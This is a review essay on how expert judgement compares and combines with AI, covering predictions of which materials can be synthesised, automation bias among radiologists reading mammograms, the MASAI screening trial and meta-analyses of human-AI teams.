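Di Gianluca and colleagues used the stricter definition, which required that the predicted ordered structure form and that the compound not have been reported before. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and compared ordered and disordered models of each product. Three of the 34 compounds clearly met both requirements.

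Disorder was again a common reason for failure. Ten targets produced a disordered version of the predicted crystal, although for three of them the X-ray data could not rule out the ordered version. In two of those three, the uncertainty arose because iron and cobalt, neighbours in the periodic table, scatter X-rays almost identically. Another eleven targets separated into several compounds.

The researchers also had trouble recognising which compounds were already known. They had screened out reported compounds mainly by using the databases' labels. Only in a later, more thorough search did they find existing papers on three of their eight successes. One of the three was already in the ICSD, but another database had labelled it "theoretical".

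Earlier tests of predicted compounds had very different success rates. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one project in which none of 15 candidates formed and another in which 15 of 16 did. The successful team searched only a single family of compounds with 18 valence electrons per formula unit. Its success may be due to how well chemists understand stability in this family. If so, expertise is most valuable in deciding where to look, before there is a list to screen. But the team also chose compounds with an unusually large computed margin of stability, so it's unclear how much of its success came from the chemists' knowledge and how much from stronger predictions.

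Three simple conditions would have picked out the successes among the 34: a low predicted chance of disorder, a position below the hull in one database, and no computed tendency for the structure to distort spontaneously. Eight of the 11 compounds that met all three conditions formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers identified the conditions from these same results, so the rule will probably do worse on new compounds. Even so, it provides a low-effort baseline for experts to beat.

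### Experts against models

In 2023, Antoniuk, Cheon and colleagues compared 20 expert chemists and materials scientists with SynthNN, a neural network that predicts from a chemical formula alone whether a compound can be synthesised. Their quiz had 100 formulas. Laboratories had made nine of the compounds, and a computer had generated the other 91 formulas by combining elements in random proportions. Each expert picked the nine formulas they thought were real. Everyone picked the same number, so differences in how strict the experts were did not affect the comparison.

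SynthNN found six of the nine, and the best expert found four. The network's precision was 3.6 times that of the average expert, who therefore found fewer than two. Random picking would find 0.8 on average. These scores correspond to a discrimination (*d′*) of about 2.3 for SynthNN, 1.5 for the best expert and 0.5 for the average one. SynthNN averaged 5.84 across 267 similar quizzes, so its score of six was typical.

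The experts did worse on formulas containing transition metals or rare earths. They also picked too many two-element compounds, which made up 31% of their choices but only 15% of known inorganic materials. Combining all the experts' answers gave much better predictions than those of the average individual, perhaps because each chemist knows a different part of the field.

The experts performed poorly, but the quiz differed from real screening in ways that favoured the network. SynthNN had trained on fake formulas from the same random generator, so it could learn what that generator's output looked like. The experts saw no crystal structures and spent only about half an hour on all 100 formulas. A laboratory deciding whether to spend weeks on a synthesis would look up related compounds and ask a specialist. The answer key was also imperfect, because chemists might be able to make some of the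 91 compounds it counted as wrong.

In another respect, the quiz was too easy. Nine per cent of its formulas were real, whereas laboratories had made only 1.02% of the 12,784 database entries from 2019–2025 that Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues used to test their own model. If hit and false alarm rates stayed the same at that prevalence, about 17% of SynthNN's picks would be right, compared with 8% of the best expert's and 2% of the average expert's.

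SynthNN has also looked less impressive on other tests. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), it found 82% of the compounds that laboratories had made, but only 43% of the compounds it selected had a recorded synthesis. The 43% figure is conservative because it counts every compound without a recorded synthesis as a failure. The researchers' newer model was more precise, but they still judged many of its top-ranked candidates unrealistic after inspecting them.

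Later studies have asked experts different questions. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had eight materials scientists rate 20 synthesis procedures written by a language model, then compared their ratings with those of another model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts on feasibility was not statistically significant, even when the comparison included only the three most confident experts. Twenty procedures are too few to rule out moderate agreement, and the comparison can't show whether the experts or GPT-4o were wrong when they disagreed.

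Another test concerned function instead of synthesis. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), Okabe, Kishida and colleagues showed ten researchers the same 200 pairs of band structures, which are diagrams of the energies that electrons can have in a crystal. The participants looked for flat bands, where an electron's energy barely changes with its momentum. Flat bands strengthen interactions between electrons and can lead to unusual magnetism or superconductivity.

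The experts' majority choice agreed with a numerical score for flatness on 83% of the pairs where neither was tied. When experts departed from the score, they tended to do so in the same direction. The ten experts form 45 pairings, and in 44 of them the two disagreed with each other less often than they would have if each had made random errors around the score. The experts liked bands that were flat over only part of the diagram, which the score ignored.

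This shared preference may be useful. It favours KCo₂As₂, a known compound that filtering by the score would discard, and other researchers have attributed some of its magnetic behaviour to a partly flat band. But one example chosen afterwards is weak evidence, and Okabe and colleagues did not make any of the new candidates their model proposed.

The best new test of synthesis judgement did not include human experts. Van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, tried to make eight oxides under the same 30 sets of conditions, a total of 240 experiments, and recorded both failures and successes. They then showed the language model GPT-5.6-Sol pairs of recipes for the same oxide and asked which recipe in each pair would give the purer product. The model was right 72% of the time.

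The model relied mostly on temperature and chose the hotter recipe in 72% of comparisons. When the researchers hid the identity of every chemical, its accuracy fell only to 68%. On the three oxides that nobody had reported making before, it scored 71%, 62% and 45%, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers could easily give chemists the same recipes. A high score on the unfamiliar oxides would be better evidence of chemical judgement than a high score on well-known ones, where the hotter recipe is often the right choice.

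### The study that MIT disowned

For about six months, one paper seemed to have measured how much expert judgement matters. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American company that had supposedly introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. It reported that the scientists discovered 44% more materials, and that the best researchers' output nearly doubled while the bottom third gained little. The paper attributed this gap to judgement, reporting that top scientists could tell which of the tool's suggestions were promising while others wasted resources testing bad ones.

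Aidan Toner-Rodgers was then a second-year PhD student in economics at MIT, and the paper attracted wide attention before any journal had accepted it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom he acknowledged in a footnote, became concerned about its validity and alerted MIT. In May 2025, the university announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion.

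The paper's figures are not evidence, so they do not even weakly support the idea that good judges gain more from AI. Later work that cites them for this idea has the same problem. The idea may still be true. The SynthNN quiz found a wide gap between the best expert and the average one, but it did not measure whether better judges discovered more in the laboratory.

Without that paper, the case for expert judgement in this field rests largely on critiques of published claims. Cheetham and Seshadri, and Leeman and colleagues, showed that specialists can find serious errors that software and its developers had missed. But they were examining claims they already doubted, and they reported the faults they found. Neither critique measured how many sound predictions the same experts would have rejected, which matters because an expert who rejected every entry on DeepMind's list would also have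 caught all its errors. Nor did either measure how many bad predictions the experts would have accepted on a list they had no reason to suspect.

The 34 compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make could provide a first measurement of how well experts choose, because both the failures and the successes are on record. Chemists who had not seen the results could choose the 11 they would make. Random choices would include two or three of the eight compounds that formed, and the simple three-part rule included all eight.

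## What do radiologists do when the machine is wrong?

Researchers have better ground truth in radiology than in chemistry, so they can test radiologists' responses to wrong machine output more directly than chemists'. They can pick cases the software got wrong, or invent a wrong suggestion, and count how many radiologists follow the wrong output.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, offers a theory of why people follow such suggestions. It argues that automation bias overlaps with complacency, in which operators busy with other tasks monitor an automated system too little, and that attention is central to both. If this applies to radiologists, a wrong suggestion should change how they look at the scan. But they could instead look as carefully as ever and then defer to the machine, perhaps sensibly, because it is usually right.

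### Following a wrong rating

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from a simulated AI that the radiologists believed was a new product. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories generally mean cancer is more likely. The AI suggested the correct category for each of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It then suggested a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

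The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Group | Average experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

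Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right. On the 12 mammograms where it was wrong, the average inexperienced radiologist rated two or three correctly, and the average very experienced one rated five or six.

These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion. The gap between the last two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, credits the study with strong internal validity, partly because it compares each radiologist with himself or herself. That controls for differences between radiologists, but the mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read.

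The study also counted every wrong category as an error. Some of these errors matter little, since a woman goes home whether her mammogram is rated "negative" or "benign", but others determine whether she has a biopsy.

### False reassurance and false alarms

A wrong suggestion can make a scan look more or less worrying than it should. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of error. The 10 readers, all from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, had a median of 14 years' experience. They first judged 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with a commercial AI tool, which marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

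The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 normal cases. On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. On the 14 wrongly marked normal cases, their median specificity rose from 21% (three cases correctly cleared) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it.

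A false alarm might do less damage than a missed cancer because a mark shows the reader where to look, and an experienced reader can examine that spot and dismiss it. When the AI marks nothing, the reader has no particular spot to check. Readers also get used to dismissing marks because detection software produces so many of them, about two per case on average in one early system.

This doesn't explain why false alarms made the readers better. If they had ignored the marks, their specificity would have stayed at 21%. One possible reason is that many of the marks had low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. A score of 35 may have reassured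 readers who were already worried about that region.

Another possibility is that readers became less willing to recall anyone. Without AI, the median reader recalled 71% of the women whose cancers the AI missed and 79% of the healthy women it wrongly flagged. With AI, those figures fell to 39% and 61%. A stricter threshold for recall would lower both, so readers would miss more cancers but recall fewer healthy women. The asymmetry would then come partly from the cases and not from a special skill at resisting false alarms.

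Every reader in this study worked without AI first, so something other than the AI could have made them stricter by the second round. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) avoids this problem by using separate groups. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with output from CAD, an early kind of detection software, and another 19 judged the same cases without it. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and CAD had failed to mark 20 of them correctly.

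Readers using computer-aided detection (CAD) recalled 21% of the cancers on which it had placed no marks, compared with 46% for readers without it. Where CAD had marked only the wrong places, readers recalled 53% with it and 66% without it. Experienced readers later judged that about six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those raised all four percentages, but the gaps remained (33% against 54%, and 55% against 67%). Readers therefore seem to be more reassured by a scan with no marks than by one with marks in the wrong places.

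Overall, readers with CAD had lower sensitivity than readers without it (52% against 68%) and slightly higher specificity (90% against 86%), although the difference in specificity could be due to chance. In the signal detection model, readers with CAD discriminated a little less well (a *d′* of about 1.3 instead of 1.5) and were stricter about calling a case positive. The groups had similar experience, but the researchers had not assigned readers to them at random.

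Less experienced readers follow false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, "unremarkable" ratings from inexperienced readers fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. Ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

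Dratsch and colleagues also found that less experienced radiologists were more biased towards suggestions that were too high. Inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on their measure of this bias, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. *The message matters* cites several earlier studies in which incorrect computer marks increased false alarms. Experience therefore seems to protect readers against false alarms much better than against false reassurance, which misled even the experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study.

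Taib and colleagues suggest that AI vendors prioritise reducing missed cancers over reducing false alarms, which readers may dismiss, but without increasing the number of marks. These two aims conflict unless the AI improves, because lowering the threshold for marking a region catches more cancers only by marking more regions. Their readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Trainees are also less likely to dismiss the extra false alarms.

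### Altered ratings and heat maps

Some developers hope that explanations of an AI's output will help radiologists notice its mistakes. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six breast radiologists at one centre, two at each of three levels of experience. Each radiologist read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI's ratings, and finally with the ratings and a heat map of the image regions that had most influenced the AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the experiment.

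The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings up or down by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. In half of these cases, the radiologist saw the AI's rating before deciding. In the other half, the radiologist decided first and could then revise the answer.

| When the altered rating appeared | Followed it without heat map | Followed it with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
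| After the radiologist's decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The heat maps may have helped less than the raw counts suggest. In those counts, radiologists followed a wrong AI rating shown first 36% of the time without heat maps and 18% with them. The study's statistical model estimates that heat maps multiplied the odds of doing so by 0.56, which would lower 36% to about 24%. The radiologists also saw the heat maps last, after reading every examination twice and getting some practice with the AI, so familiarity with either may explain part of the drop.

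The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heat maps unusually helpful. They altered the rating, but the heat map presumably still showed what the AI had responded to, so a radiologist might have noticed that the two didn't match. When a real AI makes a mistake, its heat map comes from the same faulty analysis and may highlight the feature that misled it. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heat map shows where the AI responded but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

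The simulated AI in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also showed a heat map, but all three groups still got more than half of the ratings wrong when its suggestion was wrong.

Pesapane and colleagues' results on the effect of experience are too uncertain to add much. When the altered rating came first and had no heat map, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 25 of 60 cases (41.7%) and the two most experienced in 18 of 60 (30%). This difference could easily be due to chance or to one person's habits.

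Some of the errors may not have been caused by the AI, since radiologists also make mistakes and change their minds without it. In the British trial that preceded Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, about 28% of readers' recall decisions differed between their readings of the same case with and without CAD. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) used a stricter definition, counting only cases where wrong AI advice overturned an expert's earlier correct answer. The rate was 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. This lower rate shows how much the definition can matter, but it doesn't show that pathologists are less susceptible, because the tasks were different.

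### Do they fail to look, or do they defer?

Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking data offer some support for the attention theory. When readers used the AI on cancers it had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second instead of 0.47. On false alarms, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds on average instead of 0.56. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers found no such changes when the AI was right, and concluded that readers searched less hard when it failed to mark the right area.

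The changes are very small, though. Over a 25-second reading, the number of fixations (pauses of the eye) fell by less than one, while sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points. Reduced searching can't explain much of that fall unless the missing fixation would often have landed on the tumour.

Radiologists sometimes do better when they look at less of the image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they spent more time on the regions that contained lesions (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). Their score for telling cancers from normal cases rose from 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Narrowing the search helps when the AI points to the right place, but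 it would be dangerous when the AI points to the wrong place or to none.

Other evidence suggests that radiologists often see the problem and then defer to the machine. In Pesapane and colleagues' study, radiologists followed the altered rating almost as often when it came after their own decision as when it came before. When it came after, they had already examined the images, so a failure to search can't explain why they changed a correct answer. This result is also relevant to proposals that radiologists record a decision before seeing the machine's answer.

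The researchers call this kind of revision "anchoring", which normally means staying too close to the first number or opinion one encounters. But here the radiologist's error was to abandon their own first opinion. Aubreville's experiment fits a compromise between two opinions better than it fits anchoring. In a model that treated each final estimate as a weighted average, the AI's figure had significant weight, and more under time pressure. Experts with more experience and more confidence in their ability relied on the AI less.

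*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* more clearly separates how radiologists read an image from whether they defer to the AI. In this 2026 simulation, 20 radiology residents rated breast images and chose the next step in each patient's care. When the AI's estimate was wrong but a resident still chose the correct BI-RADS category, the resident followed the AI on the next step 19.4% of the time. Residents chose the wrong category but the right next step in 4.3% of evaluations. Because they were trainees, they may defer more than specialists do.

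*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons residents gave for changing their minds after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had missed, that they trusted it more than their first judgement, or that they had another reason. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. These explanations are weaker evidence than the residents' decisions, because people don't always know why they decide as they do, as the Novartis study of chemists' selections showed.

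Alberdi and colleagues considered two explanations for their results. Readers might have stopped searching too soon when they saw no marks, or they might have noticed something ambiguous and taken the absence of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. The second explanation is more likely if readers followed the instruction to examine the films before looking at the CAD output. Eye tracking could help settle this by recording how long readers looked at the missed tumour. Readers who never looked at it failed to search, but if they studied it and then cleared the patient, they misjudged it, whether or not the machine influenced them.

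### When is it reasonable to trust the machine?

Deferring to a machine can be reasonable. Suppose that 1% of patients have cancer and the software flags 90% of cancers and 5% of healthy patients. An unflagged patient then has about a 0.1% chance of cancer, so a doubtful shadow on that patient's scan should worry a radiologist less than the same shadow on a flagged scan. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that people reading scans may be acting rationally when they treat the absence of a flag as evidence against cancer.

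*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* tested how radiologists weigh this kind of information. They took the system's false alarm rate into account when it flagged a mammogram, but not when it cleared one. This is close to correct, because the false alarm rate has little effect on the chance of cancer in an unflagged patient. If the rate in the example rose from 5% to 20%, the chance of cancer would fall from about 15% to 4% in a flagged patient and rise from 0.11% to 0.13% in an unflagged one. For unflagged patients, the share of cancers the software misses is more important. But the study also concluded that radiologists gave false alarm rates too much weight.

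The experiments heavily penalise this sort of trust. Taib and colleagues' set contained 14 cancers that the AI had missed and only six normal cases that it had correctly left unmarked. A reader who trusted the AI as they sensibly would in the clinic, where cancers are rare and the AI catches most of them, would do badly on this set. Dratsch and colleagues encouraged trust by giving 10 correct suggestions in a row, then made 30% of the rest wrong.

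Ideally, readers would notice that the machine had become unreliable and stop trusting it. In Alberdi and colleagues' study, CAD missed two-thirds of the cancers, up from about 30% in the earlier trial, where the readers had also used it. Of the ten readers who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful. The readers didn't find out which patients had cancer as they went along, so they had little chance to learn that CAD had become less reliable.

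The same thing could happen in a hospital after a software update. In an editorial on Taib and colleagues' paper, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

A strong warning that the machine is fallible may reduce people's over-reliance on it. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) found that a mild warning had no effect on over-reliance in a laboratory search task, but a stronger one reduced it. The stronger warning didn't eliminate the bias, so this is a modest exception to Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions can't prevent automation bias.

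### From susceptibility to harm

How much harm these errors do in practice depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers and readers find 39% of those instead of 71%, as in Taib and colleagues' study. A screening programme would miss about three more of every 100 cancers because of false reassurance. To make up for this, readers' detection rate for the 90 cancers that the AI marks would have to rise by about 3.6 percentage points. If the AI missed 35% of cancers, as it did in the experiment, the programme would miss about 11 more in every 100, and readers' detection rate for the 65 marked cancers would have to rise by about 17 points.

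A gain of 3.6 points seems achievable. Gommers and colleagues did not deliberately fill their study's set with AI errors. Overall sensitivity was 87.2% with AI and 81.7% without it, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The 32-point fall is uncertain because it comes from 10 readers and 14 cancers, with one company's software that the readers had little experience with. Mistakes in these experiments could not harm patients, which may have made readers less careful than usual. On the other hand, the prevalence effect could make readers miss more in a real clinic, where cancers are far rarer. The experiments show that even experienced radiologists can be susceptible to wrong machine output, but measuring the net effect on patients requires studies of routine screening, such as Sweden's randomised MASAI trial.

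## Do experts and machines together do better than either alone?

A radiologist with AI can do better than a radiologist without it and still do worse than the AI alone. Most clinical trials make only the first comparison. Many laboratory experiments make both, and their results are much less favourable to human–machine pairs.

### One radiologist with AI against two without

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, a commercial AI first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious regions for the radiologists. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers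 by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. About 90% of the examinations in this group had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Radiologists' total reading fell by 44%.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026). The detection rates below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review published later that year.

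| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the rate of interval cancers, its main outcome, was not more than 20% higher with AI-supported screening than with standard screening. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its target. Despite AusDoc's headline, it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference of 82 cases against 93 could easily be due to chance.

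The rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. The published rates imply that radiologists with AI found about 75 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be about 33. So most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light more than two years later, or never. Finding a cancer early can save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have harmed her leads to needless treatment, and both raise the measured sensitivity. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says studies of later screening rounds will help show the long-term benefits and risks.

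At least one radiologist still read every examination. Jessie Gommers, the paper's first author, told The ASCO Post that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*). The results also do not show that the radiologists were necessary, because no group was screened by AI alone.

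Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did assess AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0% to 9% more), while AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists (7% fewer to 4% more). Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore seems to have increased the number of cancers found by about 6%, although this estimate is also uncertain.

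In studies from other countries, radiologists also found more cancers when they used AI. In Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with no significant change in recalls. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were similar. The German study did not assign women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

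### How good the AI has to be

Whether AI support raises detection despite the false reassurance that Taib and colleagues measured depends on how many cancers the AI flags.

Suppose that unaided readers find 75% of cancers, and that readers with AI find 90% of those it flags and 39% of those it misses. Only the 39% comes from a measurement, in Taib and colleagues' small study. The other two figures are assumptions. If the AI flags a share *f* of all cancers:

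$$\text{sensitivity of the pair} = 0.90f + 0.39(1-f)$$

This exceeds 75% only when *f* is above about 71%.

| Cancers the AI flags | Cancers the pair finds | Better than an unaided reader (75%)? | More than the AI flags? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 72% | No | Yes |
| 75% | 77% | Yes | Yes |
| 85% | 82% | Yes | No |
| 95% | 87% | Yes | No |

The last column shows a second threshold, where the AI flags about 80% of cancers. Above it, readers wrongly dismiss more flagged cancers than they find among the unflagged ones. On these assumptions, readers and the AI together find more cancers than either alone only when the AI flags between 71% and 80% of them.

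However, the table makes the AI look better than it is because it leaves out false alarms. Software that flags 85% of cancers may also flag many healthy women whom a radiologist would send home. The break-even point also depends heavily on the 39%. If readers found 55% of the cancers that the AI missed, pairing would help once the AI flagged 57% of cancers. If they found 20%, the AI would have to flag 79%.

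MASAI's results are therefore compatible with automation bias. Its readers may have missed some cancers because the AI reassured them and found a larger number because it alerted them. The risk of such misses was probably greatest among examinations scored 1 to 9, because only one radiologist read them.

The reassurance of a low AI score can also be useful. In the earlier eye-tracking study, 12 radiologists distinguished cancers from normal cases better with AI. Gommers, its joint first author, says in the Radiological Society of North America article *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* that low scores probably helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. The study found no evidence of a difference in overall reading time, perhaps because high scores prompted a second, more careful look.

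### Experts who under-use good advice

Radiologists can also lose accuracy by giving too little weight to a machine's estimates. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some read the same patients' X-rays in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five chest specialists.

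By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Giving them clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average conceals gains and losses that cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. To find out why, the researchers modelled how radiologists combine the two sources of information:

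$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = b \times \log(\text{AI evidence}) + d \times \log(\text{odds without AI})$$

"AI evidence" is how many times more likely the AI's output would be if the patient had the condition than if they did not. A radiologist who properly weights the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own assessment (*d*) has both values equal to 1. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. For example, if a radiologist thinks a condition is 50% likely and the AI's evidence should raise that to 90%, the radiologist's estimate rises only to about 64%.

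A radiologist who gives good advice too little weight loses some of its benefit, but should not do worse than without it. The harm seems to come from a second mistake, treating the AI's evidence as independent even though it comes from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist thinks a particular patient probably has it, and the AI puts the chance at 30%. Because 30% is well above the average, the radiologist may take it as support and become more confident. But the AI has assessed the same X-ray and found it less suspicious, so the radiologist should probably become less confident. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI's evidence as independent would move a radiologist in the wrong direction.

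This under-use can occur alongside automation bias. A radiologist who moves part of the way towards every suggestion benefits too little from the good ones and is still partly misled by the bad ones. The form of the advice may also matter, since these radiologists saw probabilities, while those in most of the mammography experiments saw marks or suggested ratings.

Other studies also find that people under-use machine advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people gave AI recommendations too little weight in a separate experiment. The medical reference service epocrates describes a review in which reluctance to follow algorithms appeared in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and was strongest among highly expert decision-makers.

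Reluctance may fade as people get used to a tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the flags were reliable, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully. The rejection rate is consistent with both explanations. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too crude a measure to show which is right.

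Radiologists also differ widely from one another. Some in that hospital system rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-analysed the data from that experiment and found that better-calibrated radiologists may gain more from AI. A radiologist is well calibrated if, for instance, diagnoses made with 90% average confidence are right about 90% of the time. Average accuracy across 15 findings rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 percentage points more, roughly doubling the average gain. Less accurate radiologists also gained more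 once Martin took calibration into account. The link with calibration is plausible, because people who know how often they are wrong should know better when to accept help, but it was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration in two other ways.

How much experts gain from AI may also depend on their specialty training. Pesapane describes a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. The same software may therefore help a hospital without breast specialists more than one with them.

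### Pairs against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone.

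The second comparison is demanding because researchers identify the better performer after seeing the results, whereas a hospital has to choose in advance. Choosing afterwards also favors whichever performer got lucky, which makes the baseline slightly too high. Still, this is the right comparison for anyone deciding whether to keep a person in a process that a machine could do alone.

The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks (−0.27), where people choose from a fixed set of options, as they do in screening. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, pairs did better than either partner alone by 0.19, although that gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how most screening works.

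Results depended even more on which partner was better alone. When people were, pairs beat both partners by 0.46. When the AI was, pairs fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers ran three tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI. The table shows two of them (the third was classifying satellite images):

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
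|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. People who could spot fake reviews only slightly better than by guessing had little basis for overruling the machine.

Later work has qualified the overall result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the same set of papers and found that few gave participants much chance to learn, for instance by telling them whether they had been right. Human–AI pairs performed somewhat better in the studies that did, but the evidence is tentative.

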